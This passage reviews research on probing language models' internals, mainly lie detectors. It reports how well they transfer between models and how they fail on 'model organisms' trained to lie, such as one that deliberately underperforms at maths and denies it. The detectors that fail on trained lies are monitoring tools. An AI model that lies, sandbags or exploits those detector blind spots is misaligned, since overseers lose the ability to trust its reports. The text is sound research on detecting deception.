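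The first method, *steering*, changes a model's behaviour rather than detecting a property. The researchers averaged the activations for answers that show a behaviour, subtracted the average for answers that do not, and added the resulting vector to the model's activations as it answered new questions. Across seven behaviours, the largest change in the probability of a behaviour was 0.15 for Mamba and 0.20 for BTLM, and several behaviours hardly changed in either model. Steering also worked on a larger recurrent network, RWKV-v5, though its effect on some behaviours was weaker than on Llama 2. RWKV-v5 and Llama 2 had different training data, so comparing them gives weaker evidence about the effect of architecture.

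The *tuned lens* reads a prediction of the next word from each layer. A model's last step turns its final activations into this prediction, but applying that step directly to an earlier layer works poorly. The tuned lens therefore first corrects the layer's activations *h* to *Ah* + *b*, with *A* and *b* learned separately for each layer. Paulo and colleagues tested the lens on other Mamba models, an older RWKV and transformers, all trained on the Pile corpus. In the recurrent networks, as in transformers, the correction improved the predictions at every layer, and later layers predicted better than earlier ones.

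The lens did worse on Mamba's early layers than on those of the other models. Mamba uses the same table to turn words into activations and activations back into words, so a lens on its early layers mostly returned the words the model had just processed. The researchers suspect that this design choice, which is unrelated to recurrence, explains the difference.

The third test is closest to lie detection. The researchers trained copies of both models to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned "Alice" and falsely when it mentioned "Bob", with a separate copy for each of 11 tasks. They then trained probes on easy Alice questions and tested them on hard Bob questions whose true and false answers differed. An AUROC of 1 means the probe follows the truth, and 0 means it follows the model's false answer. The table shows some of the results for logistic regression, a standard way to train a linear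 probe.

| Task | Mamba | BTLM |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Addition | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Multiplication | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| Squaring | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Average of all 11 tasks | 0.76 | 0.69 |

The method works on both architectures, but not on every task. Mamba's lead in the averages is less meaningful than it looks, because nearly half of it comes from multiplication. On that task, another linear probe, which takes its weights from the difference between the average activations for true and false answers, scored 0.87 on Mamba and 0.85 on BTLM, so the transformer evidently contained the information that logistic regression failed to find.

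The paper's main results give BTLM an average of 0.52 for one method, logistic regression on pairs of contrasting answers, but the individual task scores in the appendix average 0.71. The 0.52 is probably a copying error, because it matches the score for the squaring task alone. Correcting it reduces the largest apparent difference between the architectures from 0.24 to 0.05.

Paulo and colleagues also built an anomaly detector, which used unusual combinations of probe scores across layers to tell Bob's prompts from Alice's. It did slightly better on the transformer, with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.85, compared with 0.76 to 0.82 on Mamba.

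All three tests involved refitting, so they don't show whether Mamba and BTLM encode truth alike. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space Cross-Model Representational Alignment Without Weight Merging* (2026) gives some reason to think that a map between them could work. It fitted linear maps between five models, including a Mamba, and tested whether a mapped activation landed closest to the other model's activation for the same input. With 32 candidates, it did so 70% to 97% of the time, and the best map connected Mamba to a transformer. This shows that the models distinguish inputs in similar ways, but not that a particular probe would still work after being moved to another model.

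### Hallucination probes that read other models' text

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates and references as a language model writes. They used two versions of Llama and one each of Gemma, Qwen and Mistral. To label the training text, they had Claude search the web for every name, date and reference and mark those it could not support.

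Plain linear probes reached an AUROC of 0.85 on the smaller Llama and 0.87 on the larger one. Probes with LoRA, which also trains small additions to the model's weights, reached 0.89 and 0.90. When the researchers refitted the LoRA probes on the other three models, with only 2,000 labelled texts each, the probes scored 0.87 to 0.90. The training method therefore works across these model families.

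The researchers then ran every model on the text that the others had written, using the LoRA probes, each trained on its own model's text. A probe's AUROC on another model's text was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its AUROC on its own model's text. Most of the signal must therefore be available to a model that only reads the text, and the probes depend little on any information about uncertainty that is available only to the model that wrote it.

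The probed model still needs knowledge to recognise an invented fact. Probes on larger models did better on text from every model, and all probes did worse on text written by larger models, perhaps because a smaller model cannot distinguish an obscure fact from an invented one. The larger models also had more LoRA weights to train, which may explain part of their advantage.

Labelling errors limit what these results can show. A human checker agreed with Claude on 84% of 50 examples, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Claude found 81% of deliberately planted errors but also flagged 16% of the unchanged details. Since the same procedure labelled the text of all five models, probes on different models could agree partly because they had learned the same labelling mistakes. Obeso and colleagues also did not apply one model's probe weights to another model's activations, so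 the experiment does not show whether a probe transfers between models.

Rathmayr and colleagues built a probe to check whether other models' answers are supported by the passages those models were given. A separate model, the *observer*, reads the passages, the question and the answer. The probe then uses the observer's activations, averaged over the words of the answer. They trained the probe on 15,090 human-labelled answers from six models, including GPT-4 and several versions of Llama 2.

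The researchers refitted the probe on four observers with 3 to 14 billion parameters. When they used all of the observer's activations and the standard penalty on the weights, the probe did worse on the larger Qwen models, with its AUROC falling from 0.851 on the smallest to 0.801 on the largest. These models have more activations, so the probe had more weights with which to memorise its training data. After the researchers reduced every observer's activations to 512 combined values, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.879 to 0.894 on 2,700 test answers. The order also reversed, and the largest model had the highest score. Without this reduction, a researcher might have concluded that larger models carry less of the signal.

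To test the probe on an unfamiliar writer, Rathmayr and colleagues removed each of the six writers from the training data in turn. The average AUROC rose by 0.002 to 0.004, depending on the observer. However, all six had answered the same questions, so the training data still contained the test questions with other models' answers. When the researchers removed those questions too, the AUROC fell by 0.003 on average, with an interval from a fall of 0.018 to a rise of 0.013. They conclude that a new writer would lower the AUROC by at most about 0.02.

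This supports the claim that the signal lies in the text, at least for the six models that wrote the answers. All six date from 2023, and newer models may make less obvious mistakes. The overall score also overstates how well the probe detects unsupported answers. GPT-4 gave unsupported answers 9% of the time and Mistral 56%, so a probe could raise its score just by recognising which model wrote an answer. For the largest observer, the AUROC was 0.894 for all answers together but averaged 0.857 when calculated separately for each of the six models. Length had a smaller effect, since comparing only answers of similar length lowered the overall AUROC to 0.881.

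Rathmayr and colleagues did not try to transfer a trained probe from one observer to another. They expect this would fail without a map between the observers' activations.

### Rift: a lie probe across three families

*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) tested transfer using three small models from different families (Qwen2.5-1.5B, Phi-3-mini and SmolLM2-1.7B). To make a model lie, Nyoma asked it to play a role in a story where a certain fact was false. For the honest comparison, Nyoma asked it a plain question about the same fact. The study used 24 facts from geography, science and history.

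Nyoma aligned the models with *relative representations*, which avoid fitting a map. All three models read the same 48 neutral sentences, called anchors. Nyoma then described each activation vector *h* by its cosine similarity to the vector *a* of every anchor,

cos(*h*, *a*) = *h* · *a* / (|*h*| |*a*|),

which measures how closely the two point in the same direction. In a toy model with two activations, let *h* be (3, 4) and the anchors (1, 0) and (0, 1). The similarities are 0.6 and 0.8. They would stay the same if another model had rotated all three vectors, since rotation does not change the angles between them. With 48 anchors, every model's activations become a list of 48 numbers, however many activations it has, so one probe can read them all.

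Nyoma trained a probe on one model's lists and applied it to another's. The AUROC for the six combinations ranged from 0.87 to 0.98 and averaged 0.933. With 24 facts, each of these figures is uncertain by about ±0.07. Taken at face value, the result would mean that the models encode lying in a similar way, which would answer the transfer question.

However, the prompts for lies and honest answers also differed in wording and length. Any language model probably encodes whether its prompt contains instructions for a role-playing game, so a probe that detected those instructions would transfer just as well as one that detected lying. The prompt-injection probes had a similar weakness.

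To test whether the probe depended on the prompt's wording, Nyoma added a bluffing game in which the model had to make the user believe something false. When both the game and the model family changed between training and testing, the average AUROC fell to 0.821. The probe had therefore learned more than the words of one template. But the instructions for both games ask for a falsehood, so the probe might have detected that request rather than the lie itself.

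The control for length was less reassuring. Nyoma lengthened the honest prompts with filler to match the lie prompts. Transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 remained at 0.87 to 0.90, but transfer in pairs involving Phi-3 collapsed or reversed. From Qwen to Phi-3, the AUROC fell from 0.96 to nearly 0, meaning the probe scored almost every honest answer above almost every lie. The probe was therefore probably responding strongly to something else, such as the filler, rather than just losing the signal. Phi-3 reacted to the filler much more than the other models, and Nyoma reports its result as unresolved.

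Padding only the honest prompts also creates a new difference between the two groups. A better comparison would give both groups the same role-playing instructions, with true statements in one and false statements in the other.

Even without these problems, a probe that transfers does not show how the models produce lies. Nyoma tried adding the probe's direction to Qwen's activations eight times, and the model gave incoherent or uncertain answers but never a plausible lie. Three small models that lie on request are also a narrow sample compared with the 31 models in the lie-detector tests that follow.

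### Stronger evidence for transfer, on easier properties

*Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) tested transfer between six models from four families, which gives 30 ordered pairs. It used 600 unlabelled sentences to fit each rotation with *orthogonal Procrustes*, a method that finds the rotation that best lines up two sets of activations. On its main tasks, the moved probes kept 94% to 99.5% of the advantage over chance that a probe trained on the second model had. If that probe scored 0.90, a moved probe that kept 94% would score 0.5 + 0.94 × 0.40 ≈ 0.88. For probes trained with logistic regression, rotations also beat a version of relative representations by 0.11 AUROC.

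These tasks concern properties of the prompt, and the study's intended uses include screening prompts for safety violations and injected instructions. Both models receive the same words, so it is less surprising that they encode such properties alike. Whether a model is lying, however, depends on what information that model has, and two models may differ in that. Transfer also tends to be easier between closely related models. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), a probe moved from the smallest Pythia model to the next larger one in the same family worked about as well as a newly trained probe.

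*Train Once, Transfer Where?* states in its subtitle that better alignment does not mean better probe transfer. One possible reason is that a map can match most of the variation in two models' activations and still lose the small part that a probe uses.

### Using the procedures together

In an invented example, a researcher has a lie probe that works on model A and wants to know whether it generalises to model B. A probe refitted on B reaches an AUROC of 0.90, but the original probe, moved to B through a map, reaches only 0.55. When B reads A's answers, a probe on B detects A's lies with an AUROC of 0.88.

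The recipe works on B, but the failed transfer needs a control. The researcher can use the same map to move a probe for an easy property, such as whether a text is in French. If that also fails, the map is too poor to test whether the two models encode lies similarly. If it succeeds, the map might still have missed the direction for lying because the neutral text contained no lies. The researcher can refit the map on unlabelled text that includes both true and false statements. If the AUROC rises from 0.55 to 0.85, the models probably do encode lies in similar ways.

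The 0.88 from reading A's answers needs a different control, a classifier given only the words. If it scores 0.86, most of the lies can be detected from the words alone, and the internal activity of either model adds little. The refitted probe's high score may then have the same explanation, so the researcher should also run the classifier on B's own answers.

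## Lie detectors tested on many language models

The studies in the previous section each tested probes on at most six language models. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK government's AI Security Institute tested four lie detectors on 31 models with openly available weights, from 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The detectors worked well when a prompt led the model to lie, and they generally did better on more capable models. But on models that the researchers had trained to lie, three of the four detectors lost much of their accuracy, and two of those three fell to about chance.

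### Four detectors on 31 models

The detectors use different evidence:

- The *reasoning judge* is another language model, GPT-5.5 Pro. It reads the answer and any reasoning that the tested model wrote out beforehand, but not the prompt that may have told it to lie.
- The *Apollo probe* comes from a 2025 study by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. It learns to distinguish a model's activations under an instruction to be honest from those under an instruction to deceive.
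- The *Did-You-Lie probe*, which is new, asks the model whether it has just lied and uses the activations at its yes or no.
- The *unrelated-questions classifier* asks 50 yes/no questions that have nothing to do with the conversation and uses how strongly the model leans towards yes on each.

Cooney and colleagues refitted the last three on every model, so they tested whether the methods work on other models, not whether one trained probe transfers between them. In their main test, Varied Deception, each model answers trivia questions under two kinds of prompt. One kind encourages honesty and the other gives the model a reason to lie, such as pressure or a role to play. The test has 64 prompts of each kind and about 5,000 examples.

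The researchers compared each detector's balanced accuracy with the models' scores on a general capability index. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if a detector is always more accurate on the more capable model and 0 if there is no such tendency. The correlation was between 0.41 and 0.71 for the four detectors. The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy was above chance on every model, ranging from 0.64 on Qwen3-4B to 0.95 on several larger ones.

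The trend has many exceptions. For example, Kimi K2.6 had the highest capability score, but the Did-You-Lie probe reached only 0.73 on it. Low scores on three models partly explain the judge's improvement. The judge scored 0.53 to 0.60 on Llama 3.3 70B and two Gemma 3 models, which are near the bottom of the capability ranking and do not write out their reasoning. It scored at least 0.74 on every other model in the ranking.

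Eleven of the 31 models are versions of Qwen, and the rest come from eight other developers, so the effective number of systems is well below 31. The sample is still much broader than those most probing methods are tested on.

### When a false statement is a lie

Cooney and colleagues count a false statement as a lie only if the model believes otherwise when it makes the statement, so they have to label the answers separately for each model, as with the earlier question about Australia's capital. In Varied Deception, they first asked each model every question under a neutral prompt and kept only the questions that model answered correctly.

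A correct answer under a neutral prompt is good but not conclusive evidence of what the model believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that a prompt can change a model's beliefs as well as its answers. They also doubt that a model playing a deceptive character is trying to deceive anyone. Cooney and colleagues accept that some of their prompts may have such effects, and use Varied Deception mainly to compare detectors.

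Researchers also define lying differently. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) compares a statement with what the model says as an ordinary assistant, so a model that plays a flat-earther and calls the Earth flat is counted as lying, even if it has fully adopted the character's beliefs. Cooney and colleagues would not call that a lie, so a detector that didn't flag the statement would be wrong in one study and right in the other.

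Belief is even harder to establish for a *model organism*, a model deliberately trained to have a known hidden behaviour. A model trained to deny something may sincerely believe the denial or have learned it as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven existing families of organisms and found limited evidence for most of them that the models believed the opposite of what they said. Asking the model is unreliable, because even a model without the hidden behaviour may confess to it. The ordinary version of Llama 3.3 70B, the basis of many earlier organisms, confessed to four hidden behaviours on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, although nobody had trained it to have them. Two ordinary Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%.

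The researchers therefore trained 13 model organisms of their own, covering seven hidden behaviours, from two Qwen models of 27 billion parameters. One type assumes that the user is female but denies knowing the user's gender. Another deliberately does badly on maths questions in English and denies it. The researchers kept only lies where the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief.

The researchers had also trained the organisms on written reasoning, so that reasoning might not reflect what the model computes. They therefore checked whether the organisms acted on the belief in tasks unlike the training examples. When asked to translate a sentence about going to the bakery into French, one organism wrote "allée", the form for a female speaker. In such tasks, the gender organisms acted on the trained belief 60% of the time when built on Qwen 3.5 and 78% when built on Qwen 3.6. On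 94% of new maths questions, the maths organisms reasoned about underperforming. Even a model that firmly held the belief might not reach 100%, because it could complete some of these tasks without using it.

### The same detectors on models trained to lie

Cooney and colleagues asked each organism directly about its hidden behaviour, which it would deny, and asked similar questions it had no reason to lie about, such as whether it knew the user's age. They refitted the three trainable detectors on every organism, so the drop in the table does not come from applying an old probe to a changed model.

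| Detector (median scores) | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The balanced accuracies for prompted lies differ slightly from the paper's own results for the two base models, which average about 0.90, 0.91 and 0.78. The drop is large in both sets of figures.

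The reasoning judge did best on the organisms, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But the researchers had selected the lies by looking for the hidden belief in the written reasoning, which the judge also reads. The judge would probably do worse on lies that the reasoning does not reveal.

Unlike the trivia lies, the trained lies were produced by training and conceal something about the model's own behaviour or knowledge of the user. To test which difference lowered the detectors' scores, the researchers prompted an ordinary Qwen 3.5 model with the gender organisms' instructions. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions still scored only 0.50 and 0.51, so this kind of lie defeated them even without training. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, which suggests that training caused its lower score on the trained lies. This control covered only one of the hidden behaviours, on one model.

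The negative result also comes from far fewer systems than the positive one. All 13 organisms are based on two closely related models, and the detectors might do better on trained lies in another model family. But the organisms do show that a detector can work on 31 models and still fail on some kinds of lie. Adding another 31 models to the trivia test would not have shown this.

### How the threshold affects the result

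On the organisms, the Apollo probe had an AUROC of 0.75 but a balanced accuracy of only 0.52, which suggests that its threshold was badly placed. Cooney and colleagues set each trainable detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of answers to everyday instructions from the Alpaca dataset. That does not guarantee a 1% false-alarm rate, or useful detection, on other conversations.

Small details in this calibration can change the results considerably. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a 1% false-alarm rate. They described averaging the probe's scores over all the tokens (words or parts of words) in each answer and setting the threshold from those averages. When Cooney and colleagues replicated the study, they found that the released code instead set the threshold from individual token scores pooled across all the answers. Correcting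 this lowered detection on the role-playing dataset from 96% to 73.2%.

An invented example shows how pooling can make the threshold too low. Suppose the calibration set contains 100 honest answers. Ninety-eight have 100 tokens each, scoring 0.2, and two have five tokens each, scoring 0.8. Only 10 of the 9,810 tokens score 0.8, so a threshold slightly above 0.2 flags about 0.1% of tokens. But it flags both short answers, or 2% of answers, twice the 1% target. Meeting the target requires raising the threshold to about 0.8, and the probe then misses a lie that scores 0.5.

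The correction changes only the threshold, so the AUROC stays the same. Researchers testing a second model should report the AUROC, as well as the detection rate and the measured false-alarm rate at the chosen threshold.

### Better results on the same organisms

In October 2026, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues reported much better results in *Telling FIBS*. FIBS ("Falsehoods in Broad Settings") is a set of 163,016 conversations from 28 sources. In most of the false examples, the model contradicts something stated earlier in the conversation, so the label is the same whichever model reads it. The researchers trained four kinds of probe on nine models from the Qwen3.5, Nemotron-3 and Kimi K3 families.

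The probes were then tested on lies that nobody could identify from the conversation alone. On politically sensitive questions that models from China often answer falsely, all four probes had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on five of the six models. On the sixth and smallest model, which has 2 billion parameters, their AUROCs were between 0.61 and 0.80.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested seven of Cooney and colleagues' organisms and one new one. Their *axial probe*, a small transformer, uses six layers of the model and every token of the last question and answer. With the model's written reasoning removed, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.63 to nearly 1 across the eight organisms, with a median of 0.91. A simple baseline did equally well. It measured how strongly the model favoured "no" when asked whether it had responded truthfully.

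Part of the apparent disagreement with the earlier study comes from the choice of measure. With thresholds allowing at most 2% false alarms, the axial probe caught a median of 37% of the lies from the seven shared organisms. This corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about (0.37 + 0.98)/2 ≈ 0.68, close to the Did-You-Lie probe's 0.65. The comparison is rough because the two studies set their thresholds differently. Hollinsworth and colleagues set theirs using each organism's own honest answers, which should help their probe, but a looser limit on false alarms might have given it a higher balanced accuracy.

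The axial probe was also better at ranking, with a median AUROC of 0.94 on the seven shared organisms, against 0.75 for the Did-You-Lie probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimated how much of this difference came from the probe's design by training simple linear probes on the same FIBS data. These reached medians of 0.74 to 0.86, depending on the layer. The more complex design therefore explains at least 0.09 of the 0.19 difference, and the training data, test questions and other differences explain at most about 0.11.

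For this comparison, the researchers left the organism's written reasoning in the conversation, and the axial probe may have detected the hidden belief partly from that reasoning. On the two gender organisms, the probe averaged 0.95 with the reasoning and about 0.82 in the main test without it, though the main test also added a follow-up question.

### A disagreement about the maths organism

The axial probe did worst on the organism that deliberately fails at maths. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that this model may not believe it has a hidden goal when someone simply asks about it. The probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93 when the conversation already contained an example of the organism answering a maths question badly. A separate tool that translates activations into answers also did worst on this organism, with an AUROC of 0.80.

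But Cooney and colleagues had the strongest evidence of belief for this organism, because it reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions. The two findings are compatible, since a model could draw on a belief when doing maths but not when answering questions about itself, as the test required.

If researchers treat a missed lie as evidence that the model was not lying, their reasoning is circular, because no result can count against the detector. Evidence about what the model believes has to come from a source other than the detector under test, and preferably from the same situation as the statement. The translation tool is a partial safeguard, but it also relies on activations and could miss a lie for the same reason as the probe.

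### Does the kind of lie explain the disagreement?

Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues released *Liars' Bench* in 2025 as a benchmark for comparing different kinds of lie. Cooney and colleagues report that detectors like the Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions method had balanced accuracy near chance in many of its settings. In the benchmark's simplest setting, described in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), a prompt tells the model to deceive, and a wrong answer counts as a lie only if the model answers correctly when not told to deceive.

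In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested probes on four other settings with a single model, Mistral Small 3.1. The table shows the AUROC of a linear probe at an early and a later layer. The last column gives the scores of probes that used activations from a follow-up question and were trained on labelled examples from the same setting.

| Setting | What counts as a lie | Linear probe, early / later layer | Trained on the same setting, early / later layer |
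|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | Claiming a property, such as being human, that the model believes it lacks | 0.76 / 0.84 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Gender secret | Denying knowledge of the user's gender that other answers reveal | 0.40 / 0.56 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Harm-pressure choice | Choosing a wrong answer in a harmful context after showing knowledge of the right one | 0.64 / 0.31 | 0.75 / 0.82 |
| Harm-pressure report | Denying knowledge of a hazardous task that the model has shown elsewhere | 0.14 / 0.13 | 0.94 / 0.95 |

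Every row uses the same model, so model size and family cannot explain why the linear probe does well in the convincing game but ranks most answers the wrong way round in the last setting. Probes trained on the setting they were tested on usually did very well, so the activations do contain something that separates lies from honest answers. However, those probes may have learned differences between the two groups other than honesty.

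Some low scores probably come from bad labels. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answer key for Llama's responses in the harm-pressure choice setting. Its answers differed from the marked ones for 13% of the examples labelled honest and 34% of those labelled as lies. If all those labels were wrong, even a perfect detector would score only (0.87 + 0.66)/2 ≈ 0.77. The checking model surely made some mistakes, but a manual check suggested a similar error rate in the underlying questions.

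If kinds of lie differ this much, a separate probe for each might work better than a general one. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues tested this idea on Gemma 2 9B in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (February 2026). They trained Apollo-style probes with instructions for particular kinds of deception, such as bluffing or concealment, and tested them on ten datasets, some from Liars' Bench. The standard instructions gave an average AUROC of 0.689, and the best single alternative gave 0.721. Choosing the best targeted probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797.

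The 0.797 score overstates how well the probes would work in practice, because the researchers chose them after seeing the scores. A fairer test used artificial conversations covering 16 known kinds of deception, and the researchers assigned a probe to each kind in advance. The matched probe beat the standard one for 12 of the 16 kinds. This supports targeting probes at specific kinds of lie, though not at every kind, and targeting requires knowing beforehand which kind to look for.

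### The effect of the training data

Training data can matter even when the model and the test stay the same. Von Klinski and colleagues compared eight earlier probes, all of them linear. They had Llama 3.3 70B answer factual questions, once as an ordinary assistant and once as a character who believes falsehoods, such as a conspiracy theorist. The Did-You-Lie probe separated the true answers from the false ones with an AUROC of 0.90. But the false answers all followed the character's prompt and the true answers all followed the assistant's, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. When they placed both answers after the character's prompt, the AUROC fell to 0.33.

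The researchers suspected that many probes confuse lying with disobeying an instruction, since a true answer does not fit the character's prompt. To test this, they trained another linear probe on data that included true answers that broke an instruction and false answers that followed one. This probe scored 0.98 in both versions of the test, and at least 0.90 in both versions on each of the three models they tried.

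Varied Deception has a similar weakness, because its lies and honest answers follow different kinds of prompt. A probe that only recognised those prompts could pass the test on all 31 models and then fail on organisms, which lie without being prompted to. This cannot fully explain the Did-You-Lie probe's results, because the probe also did well when the gender organisms' instructions were the prompt for both lies and honest answers.

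More varied training data does not help every model. Cooney and colleagues retrained the Apollo probe on Natarajan and colleagues' data and tested it on Varied Deception. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.84 to 0.92 on Qwen 3.6 27B but fell from 0.95 to 0.82 on the closely related Qwen 3.5 27B. It also fell slightly on Gemma 2 9B, the main model in the original study. Across all models, the median fell from 0.84 to 0.81. Cooney and colleagues did not match probes to particular kinds of lie, so this does not test whether such targeting helps.

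### The effect of model size

Some lies do seem easier to detect in larger models. The FIBS probes were weakest on the smallest models, and their thresholds also failed there. In a test where a hint pressured the model to change its answer, the thresholds were meant to flag 5% of honest answers, but two kinds of probe flagged 20% to 97% of them on the smallest Qwen and Nemotron models.

However, model size cannot explain why the two studies got such different results on the organisms, because all the shared organisms have 27 billion parameters. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, used probes to select a model's answers for closer review during training. With Llama models, undetected deception fell from 34% at 1 billion parameters to 14% at 405 billion. But size does not make up for unsuitable training data,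 and false alarms could rise to impractical levels when the probe's training data did not match the conversations it had to check.

None of these studies measured whether trained lies become easier or harder to detect as model size changes. Cooney and colleagues' upward trend covers only prompted lies, and their model organisms are all the same size. A direct test would involve training the same hidden behaviours into small and large models from several families, verifying the belief separately in each model, and comparing the detectors on trained and prompted versions of the same lie.
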